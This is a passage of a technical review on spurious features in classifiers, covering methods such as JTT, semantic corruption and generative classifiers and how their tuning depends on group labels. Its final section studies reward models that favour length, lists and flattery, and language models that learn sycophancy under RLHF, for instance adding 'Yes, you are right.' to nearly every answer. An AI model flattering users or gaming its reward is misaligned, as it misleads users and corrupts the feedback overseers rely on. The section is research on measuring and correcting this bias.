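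The EIIL paper shows this failure by varying the share of wrong labels in the coloured digits. With the standard 25%, colour predicts the label better than shape, and EIIL does better than IRM with the true environments. With fewer than 10% wrong labels, shape is the better predictor, so ordinary training works well and EIIL fails, the same weakness that MCOLOR exposed. The first model need not ignore the core feature completely, since EIIL also helped on Waterbirds, but the paper does not establish how to choose a suitable first model in general.

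A developer can reduce the risk by checking the listed mistakes before using them. The guess is plausible if most waterbirds on the list stand on land, but not if most are blurred. A small set of group labels helps more. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that uses such a set to train the first model to predict the groups directly and then applies Group DRO.

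### Destroying the meaning of the input

Puli and colleagues' *semantic corruption* trains a biased model on damaged inputs, so it doesn't rely on what ordinary training learns first. If the core features are gone and the model still beats chance, it must be using spurious features. Its predictions can then replace those of the first model in JTT, or the estimate of p(y | z) in the reweighting method NURD.

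The method requires knowing the core features instead of the spurious ones. For example, a developer who knows that bird species differ in body shape can cut the photographs into small squares and shuffle them. This scrambles the bird's shape but keeps the colours and textures of water or forest, and the developer doesn't need to know that the background is spurious.

In a simple example, each input has three numbers of the same size, one with its sign flipped, and the label is the position of the flipped number. So (−2, 2, 2) belongs to class 1 and (2, −2, 2) to class 2. The size is the spurious feature. Shuffling the numbers is a perfect corruption because it destroys all information about the position but preserves the size.

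In general, a corruption T(x) has to meet two conditions:

- Once the spurious feature z is known, T(x) contains no further information about the core features.
- Once T(x) is known, z gives no further information about the label, so the corruption has kept everything in z that helps to predict it.

If both hold, weighting by p(y)/p(y | T(x)) gives the same balanced distribution as weighting by the recorded spurious feature. If they hold only roughly, Puli and colleagues prove that the distance between the two distributions is at most m × ε. Here ε is the root-mean-square difference between p(y | T(x)) and p(y | z), and m is the root mean square of 1/p(y | T(x)), both measured on balanced data. A strong spurious correlation makes m large, which weakens the guarantee. For example, if backgrounds match the label 98% of the time, m is about 35, so an ε of one percentage point allows a distance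 of 0.35 out of a maximum of 2. A developer also can't measure ε without recording z.

The experiments were more encouraging than this bound. In the two NURD tests, the spurious feature matched the label in 90% of training images, and this relation was reversed in the test images. The heart task was to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from two collections. The columns give average accuracy, except the last, which gives worst-group accuracy.

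| Source of the biased model | NURD, Waterbirds | NURD, enlarged heart | JTT, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 68.0% | 65.3% | 72.0% |
| Recorded background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% | – |
| Intact images | – | – | 86.5% |
| Shuffled squares | 86.9% | 77.0% | 89.0% |
| Centre of the image hidden | 86.9% | 78.7% | 88.2% |
| Broad, smooth shapes filtered out | 83.5% | 76.0% | 87.2% |
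| Brightest pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| Random crops | 73.7% | 59.9% | 75.0% |
| Random noise | 82.0% | 69.0% | 71.0% |

The last two rows are comparisons that use no knowledge of the core features. NURD with a suitable corruption nearly matched NURD with recorded backgrounds on Waterbirds, but a gap of at least three points remained on the X-rays. Random noise did surprisingly well in the first column, so some of the gain there doesn't depend on choosing the corruption carefully.

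For text, Puli and colleagues shuffled the words of sentence pairs, because word order affects meaning. For example, swapping the names in "Jon speaks but Bob does not" changes what the sentence means. With negation words as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 67.9% with ordinary training, 71.3% with standard JTT and 74.3% with JTT based on shuffled words. Average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.7%.

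Each corruption suits a particular arrangement of features. Shuffling an image's squares can leave a small bill visible, so the biased model may learn from it and steer the final model away from a core feature. If cows often appear beside dogs, shuffling scrambles the dog too, so the final model can still use the dog. A corruption that destroys everything is harmless with NURD, because the biased model then does no better than chance and the weights stay equal. Puli and colleagues chose the size of the squares and similar settings using validation data that already reflected knowledge of the spurious feature, so these results didn't come from knowledge of the core features alone.

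### Why a network may learn the shortcut first

JTT and LfF depend on the order in which a network learns features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that order for one simple case. Each input is a list of d numbers, all −1 or 1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither number predicts the label by itself. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.

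At first, the weights on both features grow in proportion to their current size. But the spurious feature predicts the label without help from any other input, so each training step also adds an amount to its weight that doesn't depend on that weight's size. This amount is roughly √d times smaller for the core feature, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, it is about 100 times smaller. The model can still learn the core feature at this stage, but the spurious one has a large head start.

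Later in training, the spurious feature does interfere with learning the core feature. Once the network classifies the usual examples confidently, they produce almost no error and so hardly change the weights. The theorem covers extreme correlations, where λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. Accuracy then approaches 100% on the usual examples and 0% on the exceptions, even after enough training that the network would have learned the XOR rule if the third number had been pure noise.

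If λ stays fixed, the exceptions eventually stop the spurious weight from growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this case for a single idealised unit, where the core weight grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

The rate is 0.40 for λ = 10% and 0.09 for λ = 1%. If the core weight starts at 0.01, it takes nearly five times as long to overtake the spurious weight when exceptions are ten times rarer. In simulations of full networks with larger values of λ, some units learned the core feature later in training, while others kept the spurious feature.

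These results support JTT's assumption in a case where the spurious feature is designed to be simpler. They also suggest that retraining the last layer (DFR) is more likely to work when exceptions are reasonably common than when they are extremely rare.

### When more data leads towards or away from the shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts: the model, and the corrections needed where the model's predictions are uncertain or wrong. For N examples, its length in bits is

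bits for the model + N × average bits per label, given the model.

If a model gives the correct label a probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits to encode, which is one bit at a probability of one half and almost none near certainty. The first part doesn't depend on N, while the second grows with it. The table shows an invented example with three possible models. The first two need roughly as many bits per label as features that are right 75% and 85% of the time.

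| What the model uses | Bits for the model | Bits per label | Total, 1,000 examples | Total, 10,000 | Total, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.8 | **900** | 8,100 | 80,100 |
| Shape | 1,100 | 0.6 | 1,700 | **7,100** | 61,100 |
| Shape and a complicated site-specific cue | 5,100 | 0.4 | 5,500 | 9,100 | **45,100** |

The shape-based model is best between 5,000 and 20,000 examples. More data leads away from the simple shortcut below that range and towards a complicated one above it.

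Marty and colleagues tested both changes with small networks that classified handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5. In one test, colour matched the label 75% of the time and shape always did. Networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when they were plentiful. In the other test, shape matched the label 85% of the time, and the meaning of the colours was reversed between two equally common environments. Networks could identify the environment from a watermark in the last column of pixels, but only by memorising 50 patterns for each environment. They relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they relied on the watermark instead.

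Across many versions of the task, the amount of data at which networks switched correlated with the predicted amount at 0.976. Marty and colleagues based their predictions on the complexity of each feature, which they measured by how much extra loss a network accumulated while learning it. Predictions therefore require trial training runs on each feature separately, which is possible only if someone already knows the features. The networks were also much simpler than those in current use.

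Developers most need to know whether the core or the spurious feature predicts better. If the core feature predicts better but is harder to learn, more data of the same kind can help. In CMNIST, colour is both simpler and more predictive than shape, so on this account, adding more of the same data will never make shape alone the best choice.

### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an input. A *generative classifier* instead learns how probable each input is given a label, then picks the label that makes the input most probable, allowing for how common each label is. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they add noise to a picture, use a diffusion model to remove it once for each label, and choose the label with the smallest error.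 For text, they put each label's marker in front of the passage in turn and choose the label that makes the words most probable.

The reasoning is that an ordinary network can stop learning once the background explains most labels, whereas a generative model has to represent the whole picture, including the bird. In a test on online comments, the usual examples soon stopped influencing the ordinary network but continued to influence the generative model.

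Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and chose settings without group labels. DFR could only balance the classes without these labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it gives accuracy at a new hospital. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | FMoW | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
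| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 27.5% | 53.3% |
| LfF | 28.9% | 34.0% | 66.3% | 31.0% | 49.4% |
| JTT | 32.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 31.8% | 55.6% |
| DFR, balanced classes | 31.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 26.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 90.8% | 35.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets, though only narrowly on CelebA. LfF did worse than ordinary training on four of them, and JTT did worse on two, so their assumption doesn't guarantee an improvement when nobody uses group labels to tune the methods.

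On the image tasks, the generative model had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest ordinary network. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments, where the two approaches used identical networks, the generative version still scored 61.4% against 35.7%. However, its average accuracy on CivilComments was lower, at 79.8% compared with about 91% for the ordinary versions.

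This method relies on the core feature being the most consistent one. Li and colleagues show this with simulated data and simple linear classifiers. When the core feature varied little within each class (a standard deviation of 0.15), the generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious feature after only 16 examples. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both the usual examples and the exceptions. They also consider generative classifiers too computationally demanding to be practical at present, especially for images, since every prediction requires running the model many times for each label.

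### Large learning rates

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger steps generally made networks rely less on spurious features. They trace this to confident mistakes. Large steps make a network's scores grow quickly, so a network that still relies on the spurious feature becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions.

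This effect can be strong even though only 20 of the 1,000 photographs are exceptions. Suppose a background classifier chooses its answer by a score margin of 1. Its loss is 1.31 on each exception and 0.31 on each usual photograph, so the exceptions account for 8% of the total loss. If the margin grows to 5, the losses are 5.01 and 0.007, and the exceptions account for 94%. Training then concentrates on the exceptions, as if someone had reweighted the data.

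The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates tried. In the first four rows, the spurious feature was unrelated to the label in the test.

| Task | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Simple, fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Objects shown with a misleading digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
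| CelebA, worst group | Pretrained Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Trying several learning rates is easy and worth doing before adopting a special method. The result for CelebA is still far below the 88.9% that Group DRO reached with group labels. The mechanism also works only if the training data contains some exceptions to the shortcut, and the study focuses on tasks where the core feature fully determines the label. If many labels are wrong, large learning rates might emphasise the mislabelled examples instead.

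Barsbey and colleagues warn that JTT and LfF assume ordinary training has a typical behaviour, but that this behaviour can change greatly with the learning rate. A developer who changes the learning rate for the first network may get a different list of mistakes.

### Choosing which examples to label

If labels are expensive, a developer can use *active learning*, which repeatedly trains a model and uses it to choose the next examples to label, usually those it is least certain about. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) explain why this can miss the exceptions to a shortcut. A model that relies on the background is often confident that a photograph of a waterbird on land shows a landbird, so it doesn't select that photograph.

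Their method averages the uncertainty over each *source*, such as a camera, region or hospital, and takes the next labels from the source with the highest average. In the digit test, one of the four sources had the reversed colours and contained 10% of the images. The table shows how many labels each strategy needed to reach a given accuracy in the worst group, or in the worst hospital for Camelyon17.

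| Images chosen for labelling | Digits, 60% | Digits, 80% | Camelyon17, 80% | Camelyon17, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Most uncertain images | 350 | Not reached | 102 | 370 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 257 | Not reached | 34 | 464 |
| From the most uncertain source | 67 | 427 | 27 | 66 |

The usual approach of choosing uncertain images still beat choosing at random, but it is inefficient here. The larger gain comes from the record of sources, which puts this method closer to level 4 than to level 5. The method's advantage shrank when each source mixed usual and reversed images. It was also small on CelebA, where Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues think hair colour is easier to learn than the spurious feature, sex.

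### Does broad pretraining make this knowledge unnecessary?

Many developers now start from a network that someone else pretrained on a huge, varied dataset. Such a dataset contains many environments, even if nobody recorded them. Suppose the background matches the bird in 98% of photographs from half of the sources and in 50% from the other half. If both halves contribute equally, the background matches in 74% of photographs overall, so a network gains much less from using it than if it had trained only on the first half.

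The account by Marty and colleagues gives two reasons this should help. Varied environments make the core feature a relatively better predictor, and pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to learn it. In the invented example above, if pretraining cut this number from 1,100 to 300 for shape, shape would overtake colour at 1,000 examples instead of 5,000. But pretraining may also reduce the bits needed to learn complicated site-specific cues, so the later switch away from shape could come sooner too.

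Unrecorded environments are also less useful than recorded ones. Averaging over them can weaken a spurious correlation, but it doesn't reveal which relation is stable, and it doesn't weaken a correlation that nearly all sources share. The developer's own data can then bring back a correlation that pretraining had weakened.

The benefit of pretraining seems to depend on what the pretraining data covered. On Waterbirds, ordinary networks pretrained on ImageNet reached 60% to 75% accuracy in the worst group in the studies by Sagawa, Kirichenko and their colleagues, while Li and colleagues' network, trained from scratch, reached 32.2%. On CelebA, the pretrained networks reached 41% to 48%, and the one trained from scratch reached 50.5%. These comparisons are rough because the studies tuned their models differently, but the pattern is consistent with ImageNet having many bird species in varied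 surroundings and no labels for hair colour.

Pretraining did not remove the problem in other models either. All the strategies in the active learning study started from a pretrained image network, and random labelling still failed to reach 60% on the coloured digits. The pathology foundation models were pretrained on images from many sites, but their representations still contained traces of the hospital.

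These tests covered models that developers adapted with their own labelled data, so they don't show how a large multimodal model behaves when it answers questions about images without such training. In that case, the relevant correlations are in the pretraining data, which outsiders often cannot inspect. A developer who adapts a pretrained model at least knows which data could have reintroduced a shortcut, and can balance those data or add examples from another source.

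## Checking a model for spurious features nobody named

A model with high worst-group accuracy can still rely on a feature that nobody tested. The accuracy may also depend on knowledge that another developer lacks, and researchers use much of that knowledge when they choose the settings.

### Group labels in the tuning

Researchers usually train many versions of a model, with different settings or stopping times, and keep the one that does best on the validation set. If they judge the versions by worst-group accuracy, they need group labels for the validation set, even when training uses none.

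*Just Train Twice* measures how much these labels contribute. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for three methods that train without group labels. One of these methods, CVaR DRO, focuses on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for the worst group | CelebA, tuned for average accuracy | CelebA, tuned for the worst group |
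|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when its settings were tuned for that measure. All three special methods did worse than this when they were tuned without validation group labels. Tuning for average accuracy typically favoured longer training and weaker regularization, which make it easier for a network to memorise the exceptions.

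Some papers have used an even more generous rule, picking the version that did best on the exceptions in the test set itself. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports results under both this rule and selection on ordinary validation data. On coloured digits with 1% exceptions, LfF classified 71.0% of the test exceptions correctly under the generous rule and 50.4% when selected on validation data. For DFA, a method that recombines features from different images, the figures were 72.5% and 25.2%. With 5% exceptions, the gap nearly disappeared for LfF, at 88.5% and 86.9%.

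Recent work still relies on validation group labels. *ProME* (2026) trains without group labels but uses them in the validation set to choose a model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose a model for every method it compares, including those designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but the scores don't show how well the methods would perform for a developer without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) explicitly lists JTT and EIIL among the methods that need validation group labels.

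Methods that use no labels at all for the spurious feature tend to gain less. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that corrects a finished model without these labels or retraining. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Both results are well below JTT's tuned scores.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) is only an apparent exception. Its method scored 90.9% on Waterbirds with validation group labels and 89.3% without them. The result without labels still depended on knowing the spurious feature, because the creators of Waterbirds used that knowledge to put half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation set. Even average accuracy on that set therefore penalises a model that relies on the background. The paper accordingly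 limits its conclusion to validation data that resemble the test data.

### When the validation set has too few exceptions

Even correct group labels can mislead if the groups are tiny, as they were in the comparison by Delzer and Bender. With two examples in a group, a model that is right half the time has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of getting both right and looking perfect on that group.

Trying many versions makes this worse. If 20 versions are each right half the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 1 − 0.75²⁰ = 99.7%. Versions trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but the best version may still have scored well by luck.

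| Examples in the group | Smallest possible change in the score | Standard error if the true accuracy is 80% | Chance that a model right half the time scores 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 28 points | 25% |
| 10 | 10 points | 13 points | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 point | 4 points | Practically zero |
| 400 | 0.25 points | 2 points | Practically zero |

Taking the worst of several noisy scores also makes a model look worse than it is. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups and the validation set has ten examples from each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 67% on average.

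Experiments show the same difficulty. In simulations with 26,000 training points, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning for the worst group's loss reduced that loss. With 260 points, one method did worse on the worst group when tuned this way than when tuned for total loss. When there are many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends tuning on the average of the three worst, because this led to better worst-group test accuracy than tuning on the single worst one.

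A validation set doesn't have to be large if it contains enough exceptions. On Waterbirds, JTT's accuracy held with a tenth of the validation set (119 pictures) but fell from 86.7% to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, where a twentieth was still 993 pictures, accuracy did not fall. If the true accuracy in a group is 80%, about 64 examples from that group give a standard error of five points.

### Testing at a new site

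Developers can use group labels to check only for spurious features that somebody recorded. Testing the model at a new hospital can reveal a problem that nobody named, because many things differ there at once. The developer still has to choose a hospital where the spurious feature is related to the label differently than in the training data.

The number of sites matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose a model fails at one hospital in five. A test at five randomly chosen hospitals would miss the fault with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, however many patients each contributed. It takes 14 hospitals to bring this below 5%.

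Physicists use similar tests. In *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of how models go wrong, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend splitting data along physically meaningful boundaries, such as energy ranges or experiments, instead of at random. Splitting by experiment tests whether the model has learned a physical law or a peculiarity of the instruments. Cosmologists fit a model to radiation from the early universe and compare its predictions with observations of the later universe. The predicted expansion rate differs from the observed one, and physicists still debate whether the cause is new physics or a measurement error.

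As with the X-rays from Indiana, a failure at a new hospital could have more than one cause, so the developer needs more controlled tests to tell which one is responsible.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct way to test a suspected feature is to change only that feature and see whether the model's answer changes. Heatmaps and similar explanations are poor at revealing features nobody suspects, so researchers have tried to automate the search for features to change.

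Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, present a tool for images called Detect. It relies on an image generator with 9,088 internal controls, many of which change one visible attribute, such as eyebrow height or lighting. The tool works in four steps:

1. Generate an image and estimate which controls affect the classifier's score most.
2. Move each of these controls separately, and keep those that change the score by more than 40%.
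3. Show a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, the image before and after the change, with the difference marked. Ask whether the relevant attribute changed.
4. Flag a control as spurious if it affects the score but leaves the relevant attribute alone.

The researchers compared two classifiers that detect eyeglasses, a ResNet-50 trained in full on CelebA (99.70% accuracy) and a pretrained Transformer with only its last layers retrained (99.17%). They chose the Transformer because earlier work had reported that it was robust to spurious features. Yet 41% of the controls that influenced the Transformer were relevant, compared with 65% for the ResNet. The Transformer responded to face width, lighting and exposure, while the ResNet responded to eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames.

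These percentages are rough. For the Transformer, Chen and colleagues list 39 relevant and 56 spurious controls but only 60 in total, so some must count as both. Counting altered images instead of controls widens the gap to 79% relevant for the ResNet and 33% for the Transformer. Neither count measures how much accuracy would fall in use, because that depends on how often lighting or face width misleads the model there.

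Detect doesn't need a list of suspected features, but it relies on what its generator and vision-language model have learned. The generator must cover the kind of image being tested, and it can only vary what it has learned to draw. The vision-language model must be able to distinguish relevant changes from irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues don't trust it to do this for medical images or closely related species, so they skip this step in such fields. Detect still finds changes that alter the tested model's output, but an expert has to decide which of them matter.

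### Searching text for suspicious patterns

A program can search text directly for patterns. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines such a search with a test of whether the model uses the patterns found. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI.

A large language model first read batches of unlabelled examples and proposed patterns that seemed unnecessary for the task. It wrote each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, depending, for example, on whether the second sentence contains a negation. This gave 625 candidates, and removing faulty and duplicate ones left 172.

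Ravuru and Srivastava next looked for patterns that correlate with a label. Testing 172 patterns against three possible labels takes 516 comparisons, and about 26 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. They therefore corrected for the number of comparisons and required each result to hold in a second part of the data. They kept ten patterns, including shared words, negation and an unusually long second sentence.

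A correlation in the data doesn't show that a model uses it. For the final test, one language model edited a sentence pair to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another checked the edit. The pattern passed if the classifier's probability for the associated label fell consistently. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the strongest correlation, which was also the rarest, was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the test on both models.

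The patterns can then replace group labels. On HANS, a test set of sentence pairs with misleading word overlap, the best correction method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, DFR with these patterns reached 71.8% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training and 70.1% reported earlier for DFR with human labels. The search had found six of the dataset's eight identities but missed "male" and "female".

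The results on comments also show where human judgement is still necessary. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so removing it may change the right answer too. The edits show that the classifier depends on a pattern, while the language models that propose patterns and check edits judge whether that pattern is irrelevant.

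In film reviews, by contrast, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the classifier exploited none of the 13 patterns they could test. Words such as "awful" and "superb" correlated strongly with the label, but the classifier's answers hardly changed when an edit removed the word and kept the sentiment. One would expect this if the classifier responds to sentiment instead of particular words.

UNMASK can find only patterns that a short piece of code can express, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. In a check of 100 accepted edits, only 94 preserved the correct label. Edits also often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of any single pattern.

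### Ranking images by how strongly they show a cue

An earlier approach sorts the images a developer already has rather than using edited ones. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) examined ImageNet's 1,000 classes using a network whose internal units are unusually easy to interpret. For each class, they took the five units that contributed most to the score. People looked at the images that activated each unit most and judged whether it responded to the object or to something else. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs to be spurious, spread over 357 classes. For example, water was spurious for otters, though it would not be for lakeshores.

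Each image then gets a score for how strongly it shows the spurious cues of its class:

spuriosity = average over the spurious units of (activation − class average) / class standard deviation.

If a water unit has an average activation of 4 on otter pictures and a standard deviation of 1.5, a picture with an activation of 7 scores (7 − 4)/1.5 = 2. Ranking the pictures by this score puts otters in water first and otters on land last.

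All 89 models tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the ten lowest-ranked validation images per class than on the ten highest-ranked. The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the training method. Retraining the last layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images per class reduced the gap to below five points but lowered overall accuracy by one to three points.

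In about 16% of the classes, models were less accurate when the cue was present. For example, they were 54 points less accurate on pictures of car wheels that showed much of the car, presumably because they answered with a type of car. Many such pictures contain several objects, so the ranking also helps find doubtful labels.

Because the method uses natural images, it avoids the artefacts of edited ones. But the images at the two ends of a ranking may differ in more than the cue. An otter on land may also be smaller in the picture or in an unusual pose, so the gap can't be attributed to the missing water alone. The method also needs some images without the cue, a network that has learned to detect the cue, and people who can recognise it as irrelevant.

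### Why passing every test is not proof

A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues call a model *misspecified* if no choice of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data, including its causes. Tests can only compare the model's output with observations, so they can't detect a model that gives the right results through the wrong process. The shape world and the colour world are an extreme case because their pooled data are identical.

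The review distinguishes *known unknowns*, which researchers can identify and measure, from *unknown unknowns*, which they may not realise exist. If a hospital team knows that scanners affect its images, the scanner effect is a known unknown. If the team measures that effect only on new scanners and assumes old ones behave the same way, its estimate may be wrong without anyone noticing, and that error is an unknown unknown.

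Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore recommend a loop:

1. Run several tests that are sensitive to different faults.
2. Trace any discrepancy to its likely cause.
3. Correct the model or the data.
4. Run the tests again, and repeat until they reveal no further problems.

Repeating the check after a correction matters because fixing one fault can create another. In the UrbanCars experiment, training on pairs of images that differed only in background made the model more vulnerable to a misleading object beside the car. But some discrepancies don't need correcting, because they reflect real differences between patients.

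Repeated testing and correction can also mislead developers. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Once a developer has used a test site to decide what to correct, good results there are no longer independent evidence. Physicists often hide the final result of an analysis from themselves until they have settled every choice in it. A developer can similarly leave one site's data unused until the model is final.

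### What a report on robustness should state

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues advise researchers to document their assumptions and the tests they ran, so that readers can reassess the work when someone finds a new source of error. For spurious features, this record should list the features and shifts tested and the knowledge the developer used at each stage. The table gives a possible record for JTT on Waterbirds.

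| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Features tested | Background, water or land |
| Shift tested | The background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures and 50% of test pictures |
| Knowledge used in training | No group labels; an assumption that a briefly trained network gets the exceptions wrong |
| Knowledge used to choose settings | Background labels for the validation set |
| Knowledge used to build the data | The creators chose the background as the spurious feature and balanced it in the validation and test sets |
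| Result | 93.3% on average, 86.7% in the worst group |
| Result without the group labels | 62.5% in the worst group, with settings chosen by average accuracy |
| Result with fewer validation examples | 76.0% in the worst group, with a twentieth of the validation set |
| Not tested | Other cameras, lighting, places or species |

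## A worked case: reward models that prefer length, format and flattery

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picked the better of two answers to the same question. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score should depend on whether an answer is correct and useful, but reward models also learn to give higher scores to answers that are long, use bulleted lists or agree with the user.

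In the usual design, the predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

Length helps a reward model predict which answer people prefer. In the test data of *ODIN* (2024), the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of comparisons, so a program that only counted words would be right about 66% of the time, not far below the 70.1% of an ordinary reward model. Lists and similar structure also help. In the 2,500 training comparisons examined in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), when only one answer had such structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Flattery can enter the data the same way, if people tend to pick the answer that confirms what they already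 said.

Reward models can exaggerate these tendencies. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices between the two versions and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

### Why training against the score makes the fault worse

The language model's training maximises

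average score − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(score/β).

Suppose two answers are equally good and the starting model writes each half the time, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.5 higher. With β = 0.5, the trained model writes the longer answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the same 0.5 difference makes it write the longer answer 99.3% of the time.

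A reward model influences which answers it is given to score, whereas a bird classifier has no influence over which photographs people take. The language model writes the answers, and training steers it towards those that the reward model scores too highly. These may be unlike anything in the original comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons lead to a biased score, which then makes the language model more flattering.

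Raising β limits both the damage and the benefit of training. In the *ODIN* experiments, a large β kept answers from growing much longer, but the trained model stayed close to the starting one and improved less.

### Exact rules and recorded features

Few exact rules (level 1) apply to answers, but one is that a reward model's score shouldn't depend on the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) moved the correct option between positions A and D and found deviations of 2% to 28% across the positions in five reward models. Averaging the scores over all 24 orders of the four options would remove this dependence exactly. No such rule exists for length, because some questions need long answers.

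But length is easy to record, so level 2 methods apply. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token (a word or part of a word). *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the relation between length and score is not a straight line, so a fixed amount per token can't fully correct the bias.

*ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to the comparisons, while extra terms in the loss push the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's correlation towards one. The developer discards the length output after training. In a model trained on 22,065 comparisons, the remaining score had a correlation of −0.03 with length, and overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

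| Test comparisons | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Preferred answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Accuracy on the second group was still below 50%. A score can be uncorrelated with length across all answers and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same question. Some of the gap may also arise because good short answers are harder to recognise.

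Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, instead used an independence penalty, which makes the distribution of scores similar across values of the recorded feature. To test it on flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of comparisons and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 answers per question.

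| Reward model | Questions where all 50 answers had the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Penalty across all answers | 62.6% |
| Penalty applied separately to preferred and rejected answers | 19.8% |

The last version's success fits the rule that the right condition depends on which way the causation runs, since the researchers added the phrase based on which answer was preferred. But on film reviews, that version lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the penalty across all answers raised it to 88%.

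### Edited and mismatched answers

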